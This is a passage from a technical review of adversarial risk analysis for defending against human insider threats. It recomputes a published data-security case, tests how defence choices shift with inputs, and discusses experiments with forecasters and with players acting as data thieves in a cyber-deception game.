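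The preprint contains a second, smaller error. Its list of utilities for each size of unblocked attack omits the 25 units for the minor upgrade, so a small attack against anomaly detection appears as −88 instead of −63. The results for the direct forecast include the 25 units, as do the recomputed figures here. Omitting them would not change which defence ranks first in any of the comparisons that follow.

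With the recomputed values, the culture model gives −8.2 for anomaly detection, −1.3 for training and −46.3 for random audits. The preprint gives −7.2, 14.4 and −107.6. Training scores highest either way, but its lead over anomaly detection shrinks from about 22 units to 7. Joshi and colleagues' 2021 journal version may already contain the right figures.

### Averaging over the two models

A defender may not know which model fits her organisation. Joshi and colleagues suggest giving each model M a probability and averaging:

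EU(d1) = Σ_M p_D(M) × EU(d1|M)

They give a probability of 0.3 to the first model, in which other employees have no influence on the attack, and 0.7 to the culture model. All the figures below use the modelled forecast.

| | Anomaly detection | Training | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8.8 | −10.65 | −48.2 |
| Culture model, preprint | −7.2 | 14.4 | −107.6 |
| Culture model, recomputed | −8.2 | −1.3 | −46.3 |
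| Average, preprint | −2.4 | 6.9 | −89.8 |
| Average, recomputed | −3.1 | −4.1 | −46.9 |

The defender should invest in training under the preprint's figures, but she should buy anomaly detection under the recomputed ones, because 0.3 × 8.8 + 0.7 × (−8.2) = −3.1 is higher than 0.3 × (−10.65) + 0.7 × (−1.3) = −4.1.

The first model has no term for whether the culture blocks the attack, but adding one would not change how the averaged utilities rank the three defences. Every attack gets through in that model, so the term would be −50 for each defence. Averaging the models has the same effect as using the culture model alone with each defence's chance of a block cut by 30%, to 56% for anomaly detection, 41% for training and 25% for audits.

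Anomaly detection costs 40 more than training, so the defender should buy it only if its advantage over training is more than 40 before subtracting the cost of either defence. The next table gives that advantage and shows how close the decision is.

| | Direct elicitation | Modelled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 37.7 | 59.4 |
| Culture model | 28.0 | 33.0 |
| Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 31.0 | 41.0 |

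Anomaly detection is better by just under one unit on the corrected average. That is more than chance variation in the simulation would explain, since the difference has a standard error of about 0.3 with 1,000 draws for each defence. But nobody can judge the value of a data breach to within one unit on a scale of 200. The result also depends on how probable the defender thinks each model is. Anomaly detection is better if she gives the first model a probability above 26%, and Joshi and colleagues chose 30% for illustration. With the preprint's figures, the threshold is 53%.

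The correction also makes the choice of forecast seem more important. With the corrected figures, the modelled and direct forecasts still lead to different purchases after averaging over culture. With the preprint's figures, training has the best average under the modelled forecast and would also have it under the direct one, so a defender might conclude that the source of her forecast doesn't matter once she has allowed for culture.

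### The same case with different utilities

The February 2019 draft describes the same organisation, with the same three defences, chances of success and direct forecast, but Joshi and colleagues gave the defender different utilities. She loses 25, 50 or 100 units from a successful attack, depending on its size, and gains 30, 60 or 80 from a failed one. Her utility does not depend on whether she identifies the insider. The follow-up responses count only as expenses, so the best one is always to do nothing, whereas the later version always recommends a minor upgrade.

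| February 2019 draft | Anomaly detection | Training | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | −75.5 | −46.5 | −47.5 |
| Medium attack | −47.7 | −27.5 | −34 |
| Large attack | −29 | −16 | −24 |
| Expected utility, direct elicitation | −69.0 | −29.0 | −39.8 |
| Expected utility, modelled forecast | −36.1 | −39.1 | −34.6 |

Training is also the best choice here under the direct forecast. Under the modelled forecast, the best choice is random audits, which could not have been best under any forecast in the later version.

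For an attack of any given size, training is better than random audits. Audits still rank higher overall because the modelled insider makes a large attack 48% of the time under audits and only 16% of the time under training, and the defender again does better when the attack is large. The draft assigns her a bigger loss for a large theft than for a small one, but also a bigger gain for stopping a large attack, and most large attacks fail. Few organisations would consider a higher chance of a large attack a reason to choose audits.

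A defender could avoid this by measuring each result against a year in which nobody attacks. A failed attack would then be worth about zero, or slightly less after the cost of investigating it, and she would have no reason to welcome a large one.

The draft's second model, which divides the other employees into those who help security and those who weaken it, leads to the same two choices. Joshi and colleagues suppose that 80% of these employees help security, and that an insider fails to get started 50% of the time against them and 10% of the time against the rest. The direct forecast favours training (−31.2, against −33.3 for audits), and the modelled forecast favours audits (−30.2, against −37.0 for training). Averaging the draft's two models with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also favours audits, at −31.5.

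For the modelled forecast averaged over two models, the recommended defence is random audits in the draft and training in the preprint. That change came mainly from new utilities and a new second model, along with an arithmetical error in the preprint. Correcting the error alone changes the recommendation from training to anomaly detection.

Joshi presented the draft's results at a meeting in Washington in May 2019. In the slides, Joshi and colleagues show the two forecasts side by side and note that they can lead to different choices, "as one would expect". They add that the same is true of every other subjective utility and probability in the model, and list robustness to those inputs as future work.

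## How errors in the inputs change the chosen defence

In the data security case, two forecasts of the same insider led to different purchases. Before relying on either forecast, the defender needs to know how much an input can change without changing her best choice. Joshi and colleagues left that question open, but their numbers are enough for two break-even calculations that are not in their paper. Both calculations use the first model, which leaves out workplace culture.

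### How much weight the modelled forecast needs

Suppose the defender gives a weight w to the modelled forecast and 1 − w to the directly elicited one. Her expected utilities are:

- Anomaly detection: −9.86 + 18.66w
- Training: −7.60 − 3.05w

Anomaly detection is better if 21.71w exceeds 2.26, where w is the weight on the modelled forecast, so it is better when that weight is above 10.4%. A defender who is 89% confident in the direct forecast should therefore still buy anomaly detection. The break-even weight is so low because she loses only 2.3 units by buying anomaly detection if the direct forecast is right, but 19.4 by buying training if the modelled one is.

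The modelled insider would rather fail than succeed, which is a visible fault in the forecast. A forecast with such a fault can determine which defence the defender buys even if she gives it little credence, so she would do better to correct the fault than to include the forecast at a low weight as a precaution.

Small errors in the direct forecast can also change the chosen defence. The expert says that 80% of attacks against anomaly detection would be small and 5% large. Few experts could justify those figures over 70% and 15%, but the second pair would have made anomaly detection the best choice on the direct forecast alone.

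### If nobody attacks

Both forecasts take it for granted that the insider attacks. Let q be the probability that he does. If he stays honest, suppose that the outcome is worth 0 and that the defender still makes the minor upgrade, worth 25. After subtracting the cost of each defence, a year without an attack is worth −75 with anomaly detection, −35 with training and −25 with random audits. With the modelled forecast for the size of an attack, the expected utilities are:

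- Anomaly detection: −75(1 − q) + 8.80q = −75 + 83.80q
- Training: −35(1 − q) − 10.65q = −35 + 24.35q
- Random audits: −25(1 − q) − 48.22q = −25 − 23.22q

As the attack probability q rises, training becomes preferable to audits at 21%, where 47.57q = 10, and anomaly detection becomes preferable to training at 67%, where 59.45q = 40. With the direct forecast, training becomes preferable to audits at 17% and remains preferred even if an attack is certain.

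| Probability of an attack | Best defence, modelled forecast | Best defence, direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Random audits | Random audits |
| 17% to 21% | Random audits | Training |
| 21% to 67% | Training | Training |
| Above 67% | Anomaly detection | Training |

Random audits, which ranked last when an attack was certain, become the best choice when an attack is unlikely because they are the cheapest. The two forecasts agree except when q is between 17% and 21% or above 67%.

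The probability of an attack depends on how many people might attack. In an earlier example, an unknown employee had a 0.25% chance of attacking. If 100 such employees decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 22%, and with 450 employees it is 68%. On these figures, a firm with 50 staff should choose audits, one with 200 should choose training and one with 600 should choose anomaly detection. This assumes that each defence costs the same whatever the firm's size, which is unlikely for audits and training.

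Setting the utility of a year without an attack to 0 does not affect these thresholds if the attack probability is the same under every defence, because any other value would add the same amount to all three expected utilities. For example, Joshi and colleagues give 100 to an attack that the workplace culture blocks, and using 100 for a year without an attack would leave the thresholds at 21% and 67%.

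The value of a quiet year, one without an attack, matters if one defence deters more attacks than another. Suppose the probability of an attack is 60% with training, and anomaly detection would halve it to 30%. If a quiet year is worth 0, training leads by 29.5 units, compared with only 4.3 without the deterrence. Preventing attacks counts against anomaly detection here because the case gives 100 units to a failed attack by an insider whom the defender identifies, which makes an attack better than a quiet year. If a quiet year is worth 100, anomaly detection leads by 0.5. A defender who expects a defence to deter attacks therefore has to decide what a quiet year is worth before she compares her options.

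### Testing a whole set of inputs

Break-even calculations vary one or two inputs at a time, while robust Bayesian analysis varies many together, within limits, to see how much the answer changes. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) shows how a defender could use this method against an adversary.

The defender starts with the standard game, using her best guesses for the attacker's utilities and probabilities. She then solves the game again for many other plausible values. If her best defence stays the same, she can use it. If it changes, she switches to ARA and tests whether the new answer stays the same when she changes her distributions. If it doesn't, she collects more information. When there is none left to collect, she picks the defence with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the expected utility she loses by not having chosen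 the best defence for a given set of inputs. Ekin and colleagues provide algorithms for the game, the robustness check and ARA, in the same order.

Ríos Insua and colleagues test this on an organisation that has to move assets worth 200,000 units. A safe route costs 100,000. A dangerous route is free, but an attack there would destroy 70% of the assets on average. Protection costs 50,000 and reduces the average loss to 30%. The organisation dislikes large losses, so its utility falls faster as the cost rises.

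With the best guesses, the attacker strikes on the dangerous route whether or not the organisation has protection, so the organisation should take the safe one. But he barely prefers to attack. His expected utility is 1.001 from attacking a protected convoy and 1.002 from attacking an unprotected one, against 1 from doing nothing. Ríos Insua and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of values for his gains and beliefs from plausible ranges. The game's solution was not robust, since the dangerous route with protection was best in 45% of the sets, the safe route in 31% and the dangerous route without protection in 24%.

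For the ARA solution, they treated all values in those ranges as equally likely and simulated the attacker's choice:

| Route | Utility if attacked | Utility if not attacked | Forecast chance of attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, protected | −29.67 | −4.48 | 40.6% | −14.7 |
| Dangerous, unprotected | −106.03 | −1 | 76.4% | −81.2 |
| Safe | – | −20.08 | – | −20.08 |

The protected route is now best. To test this, Ríos Insua and colleagues tried 100 different ways of making some values within the ranges more likely than others. The protected route was best every time, and the safe route had a maximum regret of 8.54.

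The table also shows that the protected route is better than the safe one until the chance of an attack on it passes the break-even point of 62%, well above the forecast of 41%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the last test never changed the ranges, so none of its 100 variations would have revealed whether the attacker's possible gains were higher than the organisation had imagined. The test also checks an average over possible attackers, which changes less than the answer for any one of them. For 31% of the attackers in the earlier draws, the safe route would have been the better choice.

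### When the defender has only ranges or rankings

In the data security case, a defender who is only willing to say that an attack is between 30% and 60% likely would not need a more precise estimate. Training is the best choice throughout that range, whether she uses either of the two forecasts for the size of the attack or any blend of them.

Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo (2020), in *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information*, developed methods for working out what the defender can infer about an adversary's likely actions when some parameters of his decision model are left unspecified. The methods also allow for incomplete information about the beliefs and preferences of everyone involved, including the defender. In their military example, the defender has to protect a supply company from an opponent who uses drones to find targets for his artillery.

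One tool is stochastic dominance. An option dominates another if, for every level of result, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better, and for at least one level it is more likely to. Anyone who ranks the results the same way will then prefer the dominant option, however strong or weak their preferences are.

Suppose an insider can steal files through his own account or a colleague's. He thinks his own account gives him a 30% chance of a large haul, a 40% chance of a small one and a 30% chance of getting caught. For the colleague's account, he puts the chances at 40%, 40% and 20%. Using the colleague's account dominates, so the defender can drop the other plan from her forecast without knowing how much he wants the files or fears dismissal. If the chances for the colleague's account were 50%, 10% and 40%, neither plan would dominate. The defender would then have to keep both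 plans in her forecast, because a bold insider might use the colleague's account while a cautious one might use his own.

The defender may therefore have only a shorter list of attacks, without a probability for each, and perhaps several defences that she can't rank. She also still has to know how the insider ranks the outcomes. If she gets that ranking wrong, as in the data security case, a forecast based on dominance will be wrong too.

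McLay, Rothschild and Guikema's *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2012) deals with uncertainties that a defender can bound but cannot describe with probabilities. As Ríos Insua and colleagues explain, the attacker in this model is a level-k thinker who sees only signals of the defence, such as an occasional guard at a gate. The defender sets upper and lower limits for the uncertain parameters and works out the outcome under the worst combination.

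In the audit game, the audit rate needed to deter theft was 1/3 for an insider who would gain 5 and 2/3 for one who would gain 20. Suppose the defender knows only that the insider's gain is between 5 and 20, and that his estimate of the audit rate is off by at most 10 percentage points. In the worst case, he would gain 20 and underestimates the rate by 10 points, so the defender has to audit 77% of the time to deter him, at a cost of 0.77.

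Suppose the defender thinks there is a 1% chance that the insider would gain 20 from a theft and a 99% chance that he would gain 5. An audit rate of 44% deters an insider who would gain 5, even if he underestimates the rate. It costs 0.44 in audits and 0.01 × 0.56 × 10 = 0.06 in expected thefts, or 0.50 in total. The worst-case rate costs about 50% more and is worth it only if the chance that he would gain 20 is above about 6%.

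### Simulations with the wrong opponent

These methods test whether the recommended defence stays the same when the inputs change. Simulation can also measure how much worse the defender does with a wrong model of the opponent, because the researcher decides what the simulated opponent is really like.

The traveller in *Adversarial Graph Traversal* crosses a six-by-six grid, paying for each move and collecting a reward at each new point. An opponent, if there is one, can cut the reward at a neighbouring point by 30%. Banks and three co-authors generated 100 grids and ran every combination of four factors on each:

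- no opponent, one who cuts the best reward nearby, or one who usually cuts the second-best because he expects her to avoid the best;
- a traveller who plans for an opponent, or one who doesn't;
- accurate beliefs about the average rewards and costs, or beliefs 10% too high or too low;
- three ways of searching for a route.

The experiment covered 54 combinations in 5,400 runs. The traveller earned about 70 on average without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Planning for an opponent who didn't exist lowered her score by nearly 5 points, and ignoring one who did lowered it by about the same amount. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she should plan for an opponent only when she thinks the chance that he is there is above 50%. An employer can't use that 50% threshold, because her own two mistakes will rarely do equal harm, but she faces the same trade-off when she considers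 whether anyone on her staff would attack at all.

The published breakdown of the results also suggests that good modelling matters much less than the opponent's presence and type, which account for about 66% of the variation in rewards. The interaction between the kind of opponent and whether the traveller planned for one accounts for less than 1%. Errors of 10% in her beliefs about the rewards made virtually no difference when an opponent was present. However, the simulation made planning for him easy, because the traveller who did so knew the size of his cuts and had considered both of his possible strategies. An insider with a strategy the defender had not considered would be a harder test.

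Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, came closer to that. Their defender protects a network of 16 computers and devices by placing decoys at random, with a chosen probability for each location. The attacker sees the probabilities and picks a target. Rahman and colleagues tuned one defence to an attacker who makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often, and compared it with the standard game-theoretic defence. The standard defence assumes a flawless attacker who picks the target that suits the defender when several are equally good for him.

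They then fixed both defences and tried them against 18 attackers. Some made mistakes at a different rate or in a different statistical pattern. Others accepted any target that was nearly the best, chose at random part of the time, or picked the best target against a defender who places decoys evenly. The tuned defence did better against 12 of the attackers, slightly worse against 4 and about the same against 2. Its losses of 0.12 to 0.24 units came against attackers who concentrated on a single best target. Its largest gain was 1.08 units, against an attacker who chose whichever of the nearly best targets hurt the defender most.

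The defender's utility in most of these contests was around −78, so the differences are tiny. They were much larger when Rahman and colleagues scored the same vulnerabilities under an older system. The defender expected a utility of −63.1 from the standard defence but got about −80 against attackers who make mistakes, while the tuned defence gave −65.5 against the attacker it was designed for. The standard defence left nine targets equally attractive to the attacker, and attacks on some of them would harm the defender far more than attacks on others. She expected −63.1 because she assumed he would choose the target that harmed her least.

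Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variants of the game. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with their other results. In the game for which they list average utilities, the gap is 0.19 on a base of −77.4, or about 0.25%. Even under the older scoring, the gap is less than 20%.

The finding about ties is more useful to a defender than the percentages. ARA largely avoids the problem if she puts continuous distributions on the insider's utilities, because two attacks are almost never exactly equal in value to a simulated insider. She can still face the problem if she replaces those distributions with single best guesses and chooses a defence that leaves him indifferent, such as an audit rate of exactly 1/3 in the audit game.

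### Average results or the worst case

A defender with little basis for her probabilities may prefer not to use them and to choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. The data security case shows what she gives up by doing so. Suppose there are three possibilities: an attack that follows the direct forecast, an attack that follows the modelled forecast, and no attack.

| | Worst result, if a quiet year is worth 0 | Worst result, if a quiet year is worth 100 | Maximum regret |
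|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −75 | −9.9 | 50 |
| Training | −35 | −10.65 | 19.4 |
| Random audits | −56.8 | −56.8 | 57 |

Under the worst-case rule, the defender chooses training if a quiet year is worth 0. If it is worth 100, she chooses anomaly detection, whose worst case is then better by less than one unit. The choice changes because, when a quiet year is worth 0, the worst outcome with anomaly detection is that nobody attacks. She no longer has to estimate the chance of an attack, but her choice now depends on the value of a quiet year, which did not affect the expected-utility thresholds. Minimising the maximum regret avoids this dependence, because regret compares the defences within each possibility, and it leads her to choose training in both cases.

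The best argument for planning around the worst case is that an insider knows the defences and chooses where to strike, so he may pick a target that the defender thinks he is unlikely to choose. Her forecast may also be badly wrong without her being able to tell. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) offers some evidence from machine learning, where an opponent alters the inputs to a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. When the opponent had the aim that a classifier was trained against, that classifier was always more accurate than one trained against the worst possible alterations. When he instead had whichever other aim did the most damage, worst-case training usually did better. Spreading some of the training over other possible aims reduced the damage from a wrong guess, but against most opponents the classifier still did worse than one with worst-case training.

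This argument is strongest for an organisation where one successful attack by an insider would do irreparable harm, such as a plant that handles nuclear material. It is also stronger if the cautious defence costs little more than the alternative.

The worst-case rule is weaker in an ordinary office because it makes no use of the knowledge that almost no employees will ever attack. The defender can also always imagine a more determined insider with better access, so the defence she chooses under this rule depends on where she stops imagining. Expected utility lets her use even weak evidence that attacks are rare.

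An attacker who makes mistakes can be worse for the defender than a flawless one. In a smaller network that Rahman and colleagues studied, the defender's best possible result was −48.9 against a flawless attacker and −51.2 against one who made a moderate number of mistakes. A defender who assumed perfect rationality as a precaution would have prepared for the easier opponent.

Rahman and colleagues designed one defence to do best on average over six levels of attacker error, and another to do best at the worst of the six. The two defences performed identically to two decimal places. In the data security case, however, the two rules can lead to different choices, so the defender has reason to find out more before she buys.

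Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest using the value of information to decide whether further modelling is worthwhile. Suppose the defender puts the chance of an attack at 50%. Training is then the best choice under both forecasts, so learning which forecast is right would be worth nothing. If she could learn whether an attack was coming, she would choose anomaly detection if it was and audits if it wasn't. With the modelled forecast, that would raise her expected utility from −22.8 to −8.1. No investigation could give her that certainty, so the gain of 14.7 units is an upper limit on the value of better evidence about the chance of an attack. It is still a reason to look for such evidence before refining her estimate of how large the attack would be.

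## Laboratory experiments with forecasters and with people playing insiders

Using a model to forecast what an insider will do relies on two assumptions that the calculations so far could not test. The first is that forecasters predict an opponent better by working through his decision than by stating a probability directly. Researchers have tested this by asking members of the public to forecast what well-known people would do. The second is that the insider chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which researchers have tested by paying people to play thieves in a computer game.

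### Forecasting through the opponent's decision

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested the simplest model of an opponent, in which he acts if his chance of success exceeds a threshold. Two of the four researchers, Jesus Rios and David Rios Insua, had helped to create ARA. In April 2019, 96 people came to a laboratory in Spain and considered three decisions that someone might make in the next 30 days. Would Theresa May, then the British prime minister, call an election? Would the head of Coca-Cola announce a cannabis drink? Would the tennis player Rafael Nadal enter a hard-court competition? For each decision, the participants had four tasks:

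1. Give the probability that the person will act.
2. Give the lowest chance of success at which the person would act.
3. Give the chance that the action would succeed.
4. Give the probability that the person will act once more, with the option of changing the first answer.

The first task is direct elicitation, and the second and third supply the parts of a modelled forecast. Participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and their pay depended on how accurate their forecasts were.

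In the third task, participants estimated May's real chance of winning, whereas the model requires May's own estimate of it. The two estimates may be close for a prime minister with access to the same polls as everyone else, but an insider can be badly wrong about his chances, and he bases his choice on his own estimate.

Gomez and colleagues tried four ways to make a forecast from b, the threshold from the second task, and c, the chance of success from the third. The last two columns show the forecast each one gives for a person who probably won't act and for one who almost certainly won't.

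| Rule | Forecast | b = 0.6, c = 0.4 | b = 0.9, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utility maximisation | 1 if c > b, ½ if c = b, 0 if c < b | 0% | 0% |
| Ratio rule | c / (c + b) | 40% | 10% |
| Logit rule | eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵇ) | 45% | 31% |
| Normal rule, with σ = 0.2 | Φ((c − b) / σ) | 16% | 0.003% |

The normal rule is the ARA forecast. It treats the forecaster's two answers as uncertain. σ is the standard deviation of the error in their difference, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. (The preprint divides by σ² instead, apparently by mistake.) Gomez and colleagues set σ themselves, assigning smaller values to participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly. The ratio and logit rules come from research on consumer choice and allow for a decision-maker who doesn't always pick his best option.

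The experimenters compared the forecasts using the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², so a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the probability she believes.

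About 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Someone who thinks the chance of success is above the threshold should give the action a probability of more than 50%, but 30% of the 288 sets of answers broke this rule in one direction or the other. The answers were still far from random, since about 49% of the sets would have been contradictory if the direct forecasts had been unrelated to the other two answers.

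Strict utility maximisation gave worse Brier scores than the direct answers, because it turns every small difference between b and c into a forecast of 0 or 100%. The other three rules had similar scores, all better than those of the direct answers. They improved the weaker forecasters' scores but made the best forecasters' scores worse.

Thinking about the threshold and the chance of success may also have helped directly. Most participants repeated their first answer in the fourth task, but when they changed it, the new answer scored 0.05 better on average. Every participant did all four tasks, so there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice without the tasks in between, and reconsidering the answer for any reason might have produced the same gain.

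### Better scores without better insight

About half of the recombined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. May did not call a general election that spring, Coca-Cola did not announce a cannabis drink, and Nadal spent the following weeks playing on clay. Because none of the three events happened, a score above 0.25 means that the forecast gave the action a probability above 50%. The direct answers were above 50% in 41% of cases. The threshold and the chance of success implied action in 47% of cases, and in those cases all four rules give a forecast above 50%.

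So recombining the answers put slightly more forecasts on the wrong side of 50% than asking directly did. The softer rules probably scored better on average because their mistakes were less extreme. Suppose half of a group says 10% and the other half 90%, and the event doesn't happen. Their average score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Moving every answer halfway towards 50% gives forecasts of 30% and 70% and improves the average to (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29, although nobody has learned anything about the opponent.

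The logit rule makes forecasts cautious in this way. Because b and c both lie between 0 and 1, its forecast always stays between 27% and 73%, and its worst possible Brier score is 0.53, compared with 1 for a direct answer. A fair comparison would pull the direct answers towards 50% by a similar amount before scoring them, but Gomez and colleagues compared the recombined forecasts with the direct answers as given.

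An employer could not forecast theft by an ordinary employee with a rule whose forecasts never fall below 27%. The normal rule has no such minimum, but its forecasts depend heavily on σ. In the table's first example, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 would almost double the forecast, from 16% to 31%.

Gomez and colleagues also averaged the recombined forecasts of the participants who had been consistent on all three questions, which gave a score of 0.194. That is better than 0.25, but averaging several people's forecasts usually improves the score whether or not the people are consistent. The score is also modest given that none of the three events happened, since a forecast of 30% for each would have scored 0.09.

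With only three events, the experiment can't show which method forecasts better in general, however many people took part. None of the three events happened, so any method that tended to give lower probabilities would have looked good. The participants were also not security experts. They could not influence the people whose decisions they were forecasting, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge how a defence would change the chance of an attack.

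Strict utility maximisation scored poorly, which is evidence against relying on single best guesses. ARA avoids them by using random utilities and probabilities. The experiment therefore supports allowing for uncertainty, but gives much weaker support for the idea that modelling the opponent improves the forecast.

### Acting out the conflict

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested a method that requires no utilities. Students read short descriptions of the parties to a real conflict and act out the dispute in those roles, and the decision they reach serves as the forecast. According to his collaborator Scott Armstrong in Knowledge at Wharton, people using unaided judgement correctly predicted 27% of the decisions in five conflicts, no better than chance. Twenty-one game theorists correctly predicted 28%, and role-playing by 352 students correctly predicted 61%.

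Armstrong argued in a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that the biases in Green's design favoured the game theorists, so the real advantage of role-playing was probably larger. The choice of conflicts might have favoured role-playing, so Green added three of the types that game theorists preferred. The game theorists did better than before, but role-playing still compared well with their forecasts.

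These findings are a problem for ARA, because one might expect game theorists to be good at modelling an opponent. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, later tested something closer to what a defender does in ARA. They had people, including 27 naval postgraduate students, think about how each party in a conflict would see the situation before forecasting its decision. Across nine conflicts, this did not improve accuracy, whereas groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

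A supporter of ARA can reply that it asks the forecaster for separate judgements and combines them by formula, while role thinking leaves her to combine everything in her head. This difference may matter, but nobody has shown that it does by running both methods on the same cases. Gomez and colleagues themselves recommend comparing ARA with role-playing.

Role-playing has an obvious advantage when two groups bargain, because each side's offers change what the other does next. It has less of an advantage with an insider, who usually decides alone and hides his decision. A firm could still ask staff to act out a round of redundancies and see whether anyone playing an engineer takes the firm's designs with him. This might reveal a motive or method that the security team had missed. It would be a poor way to estimate how often engineers steal, because people who know the exercise is about theft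 will probably steal far more often than real employees do.

### Playing the thief

The second assumption, that insiders maximise expected utility, has been tested more. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, recruited players online for the Insider Attack Game. Each player plays an employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers while two security analysts each watch one. For each computer, the screen shows the reward for attacking it unwatched, the penalty for attacking it while an analyst is watching, and how often the analysts watch it. This setup resembles the earlier audit game with an announced audit rate.

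Once the player has picked a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is watching it. The player then attacks or withdraws, and withdrawing scores zero. Every watched computer carries a warning, but so do about half of the unwatched ones. The player makes 100 attempts over four rounds, each with different computers. Players earned $1 plus two cents a point, up to a bonus of $4.50.

The analysis covered 290 players in three groups. One group never saw a warning, a second saw the mixture of true and false warnings, and a third also learned how often the warning for the chosen computer was false.

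| Group | Players | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| True and false warnings, with the rate of false ones | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

The predictions assume a perfectly rational player who wants as many points as possible. Without warnings, every computer was worth attacking on average, and the players behaved almost exactly as predicted. With warnings, they were predicted to attack only when no warning appeared, about a third of the time. But they attacked more than 70% of the time when they saw a warning, and equally often whether it was true or false.

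The warnings still helped the defender, because attacks on unwatched computers fell from nearly 100% to about 80%. But a defender who relied on the prediction would have expected them to fall to 50%.

### A prediction that depends on a tie

This looks like strong evidence against expected utility, but a warned player had nothing to gain or lose on average by attacking. The algorithm that controls the warnings sends as many false ones as it can without making it profitable to ignore them. If the analysts watch a computer with probability m, it sends a false warning to an unwatched computer with probability:

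(penalty × m) / (reward × (1 − m))

One computer in the first round had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 36% chance that an analyst was watching. The algorithm therefore sends false warnings on 0.36/0.64 = 56% of the occasions when nobody is watching. True and false warnings each occur on 36% of all occasions, so a warned player who attacks is equally likely to win or lose 5 points and gets zero on average, the same as for withdrawing.

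The predicted attack rate of 33% therefore requires every player to obey the warning when attacking and withdrawing are tied. Cranford and colleagues mention in a note that the algorithm keeps the average gain from ignoring a warning very slightly below zero, but a player could hardly notice the difference. At an exact tie, players could maximise their expected points with any attack rate from 33% to 100%. With the game's payoffs, a player who obeyed every warning and one who ignored them all would both expect about 140 points. A slight taste for risk, or boredom with pressing "no", would be enough to make someone attack.

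ARA would not have predicted 33% either. If the defender modelled a warned player's perceived gain from attacking as a distribution centred on zero, half of her simulated warned players would attack. The forecast would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%, which is still too low but much closer to 80%. To test whether people maximise expected utility, an experiment has to give warned players different expected payoffs from attacking and not attacking.

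Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, partly adapted the warnings to each player's behavior. For 99 new players, the first ten attempts carried only true warnings, and the next ten included false ones. After that, an algorithm decided every ten attempts whether to go back to true warnings, based on how often the player had been ignoring them. About 44% of the players attacked at least 95% of the time. The algorithm gave them true warnings almost throughout, and they continued to attack and lose.

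These players had a clear reason to stop. If the payoffs were those of the original game and a player chose evenly among the computers, obeying true warnings throughout would earn about 330 points, compared with 140 for attacking every time, a difference of about $1.90 at a cent a point. When the researchers asked about strategy afterwards, nearly a quarter of this group said they had ignored the warnings, and another tenth said they always attacked. Some may have wanted to finish quickly, but others apparently never used the warning. An expected-utility model can fit their choices only if we assume they had odd beliefs or liked attacking.

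In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues kept the tie but cut both true and false warnings by a quarter. A warned player's average gain stayed at zero, but some watched computers now carried no warning. Players who saw fewer warnings obeyed them more often. Someone who cares only about average points has no reason to react this way, although because of the tie he would lose no points on average by doing so.

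Cooney and colleagues proved that showing fewer warnings leaves the defender worse off against a perfectly rational attacker, but in their experiment with human players it left her better off. She did better still when they adjusted the number of warnings for each computer, using models fitted to 17,786 decisions by earlier players. Another scheme, which adjusted only the proportion of false warnings, showed too many and did worse than the original algorithm.

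### A thief who remembers

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' behaviour with instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling what happened in similar situations. Their simulated player stores each attempt as a memory containing the situation, the choice and the result. When a warning appears, it averages the results of its earlier attacks after warnings, giving recent ones more weight, and attacks if the average is above zero. If we ignore random noise and differences between situations, a memory from t attempts ago has a weight of 1/√t.

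Suppose he has attacked after a warning once before and won 5 points. He expects to win 5 again, so he attacks, but this time he loses 5. At the next warning, the loss is one attempt old and has a weight of 1, and the win is two attempts old and has a weight of 0.71. The weighted average is (−5 + 0.71 × 5)/1.71 = −0.9, so he withdraws.

But the model also stores what he expected. His expectation of 5 from the last attempt is added to the other two memories with a weight of 1, so the average becomes (−5 + 0.71 × 5 + 5)/2.71 = 1.3, and he attacks again despite the loss. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias. It raises the simulated attack rate after a warning from about 50% to nearly the 75% they observed.

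In the group with true and false warnings, the model's predicted attack rate differed from the actual rate by about 4 percentage points on a typical attempt. The model also reproduced the range from cautious players to those who nearly always attacked. For the group that knew how often warnings were false, the model fitted well only if the simulated player ignored that information, which suggests that the real players ignored it too.

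The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had revised the model after seeing how people played. An earlier version did not store expectations and attacked too rarely. New experiments are a better test, and the results have been mixed:

- **A starting balance.** A total below zero did not reduce a player's pay in the original game, so early losses may not have felt real. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*, gave some of 396 players 100 points at the start. The model predicted fewer attacks. That happened in the first two rounds if players could see how often the analysts watched each computer, but not if this information was hidden.
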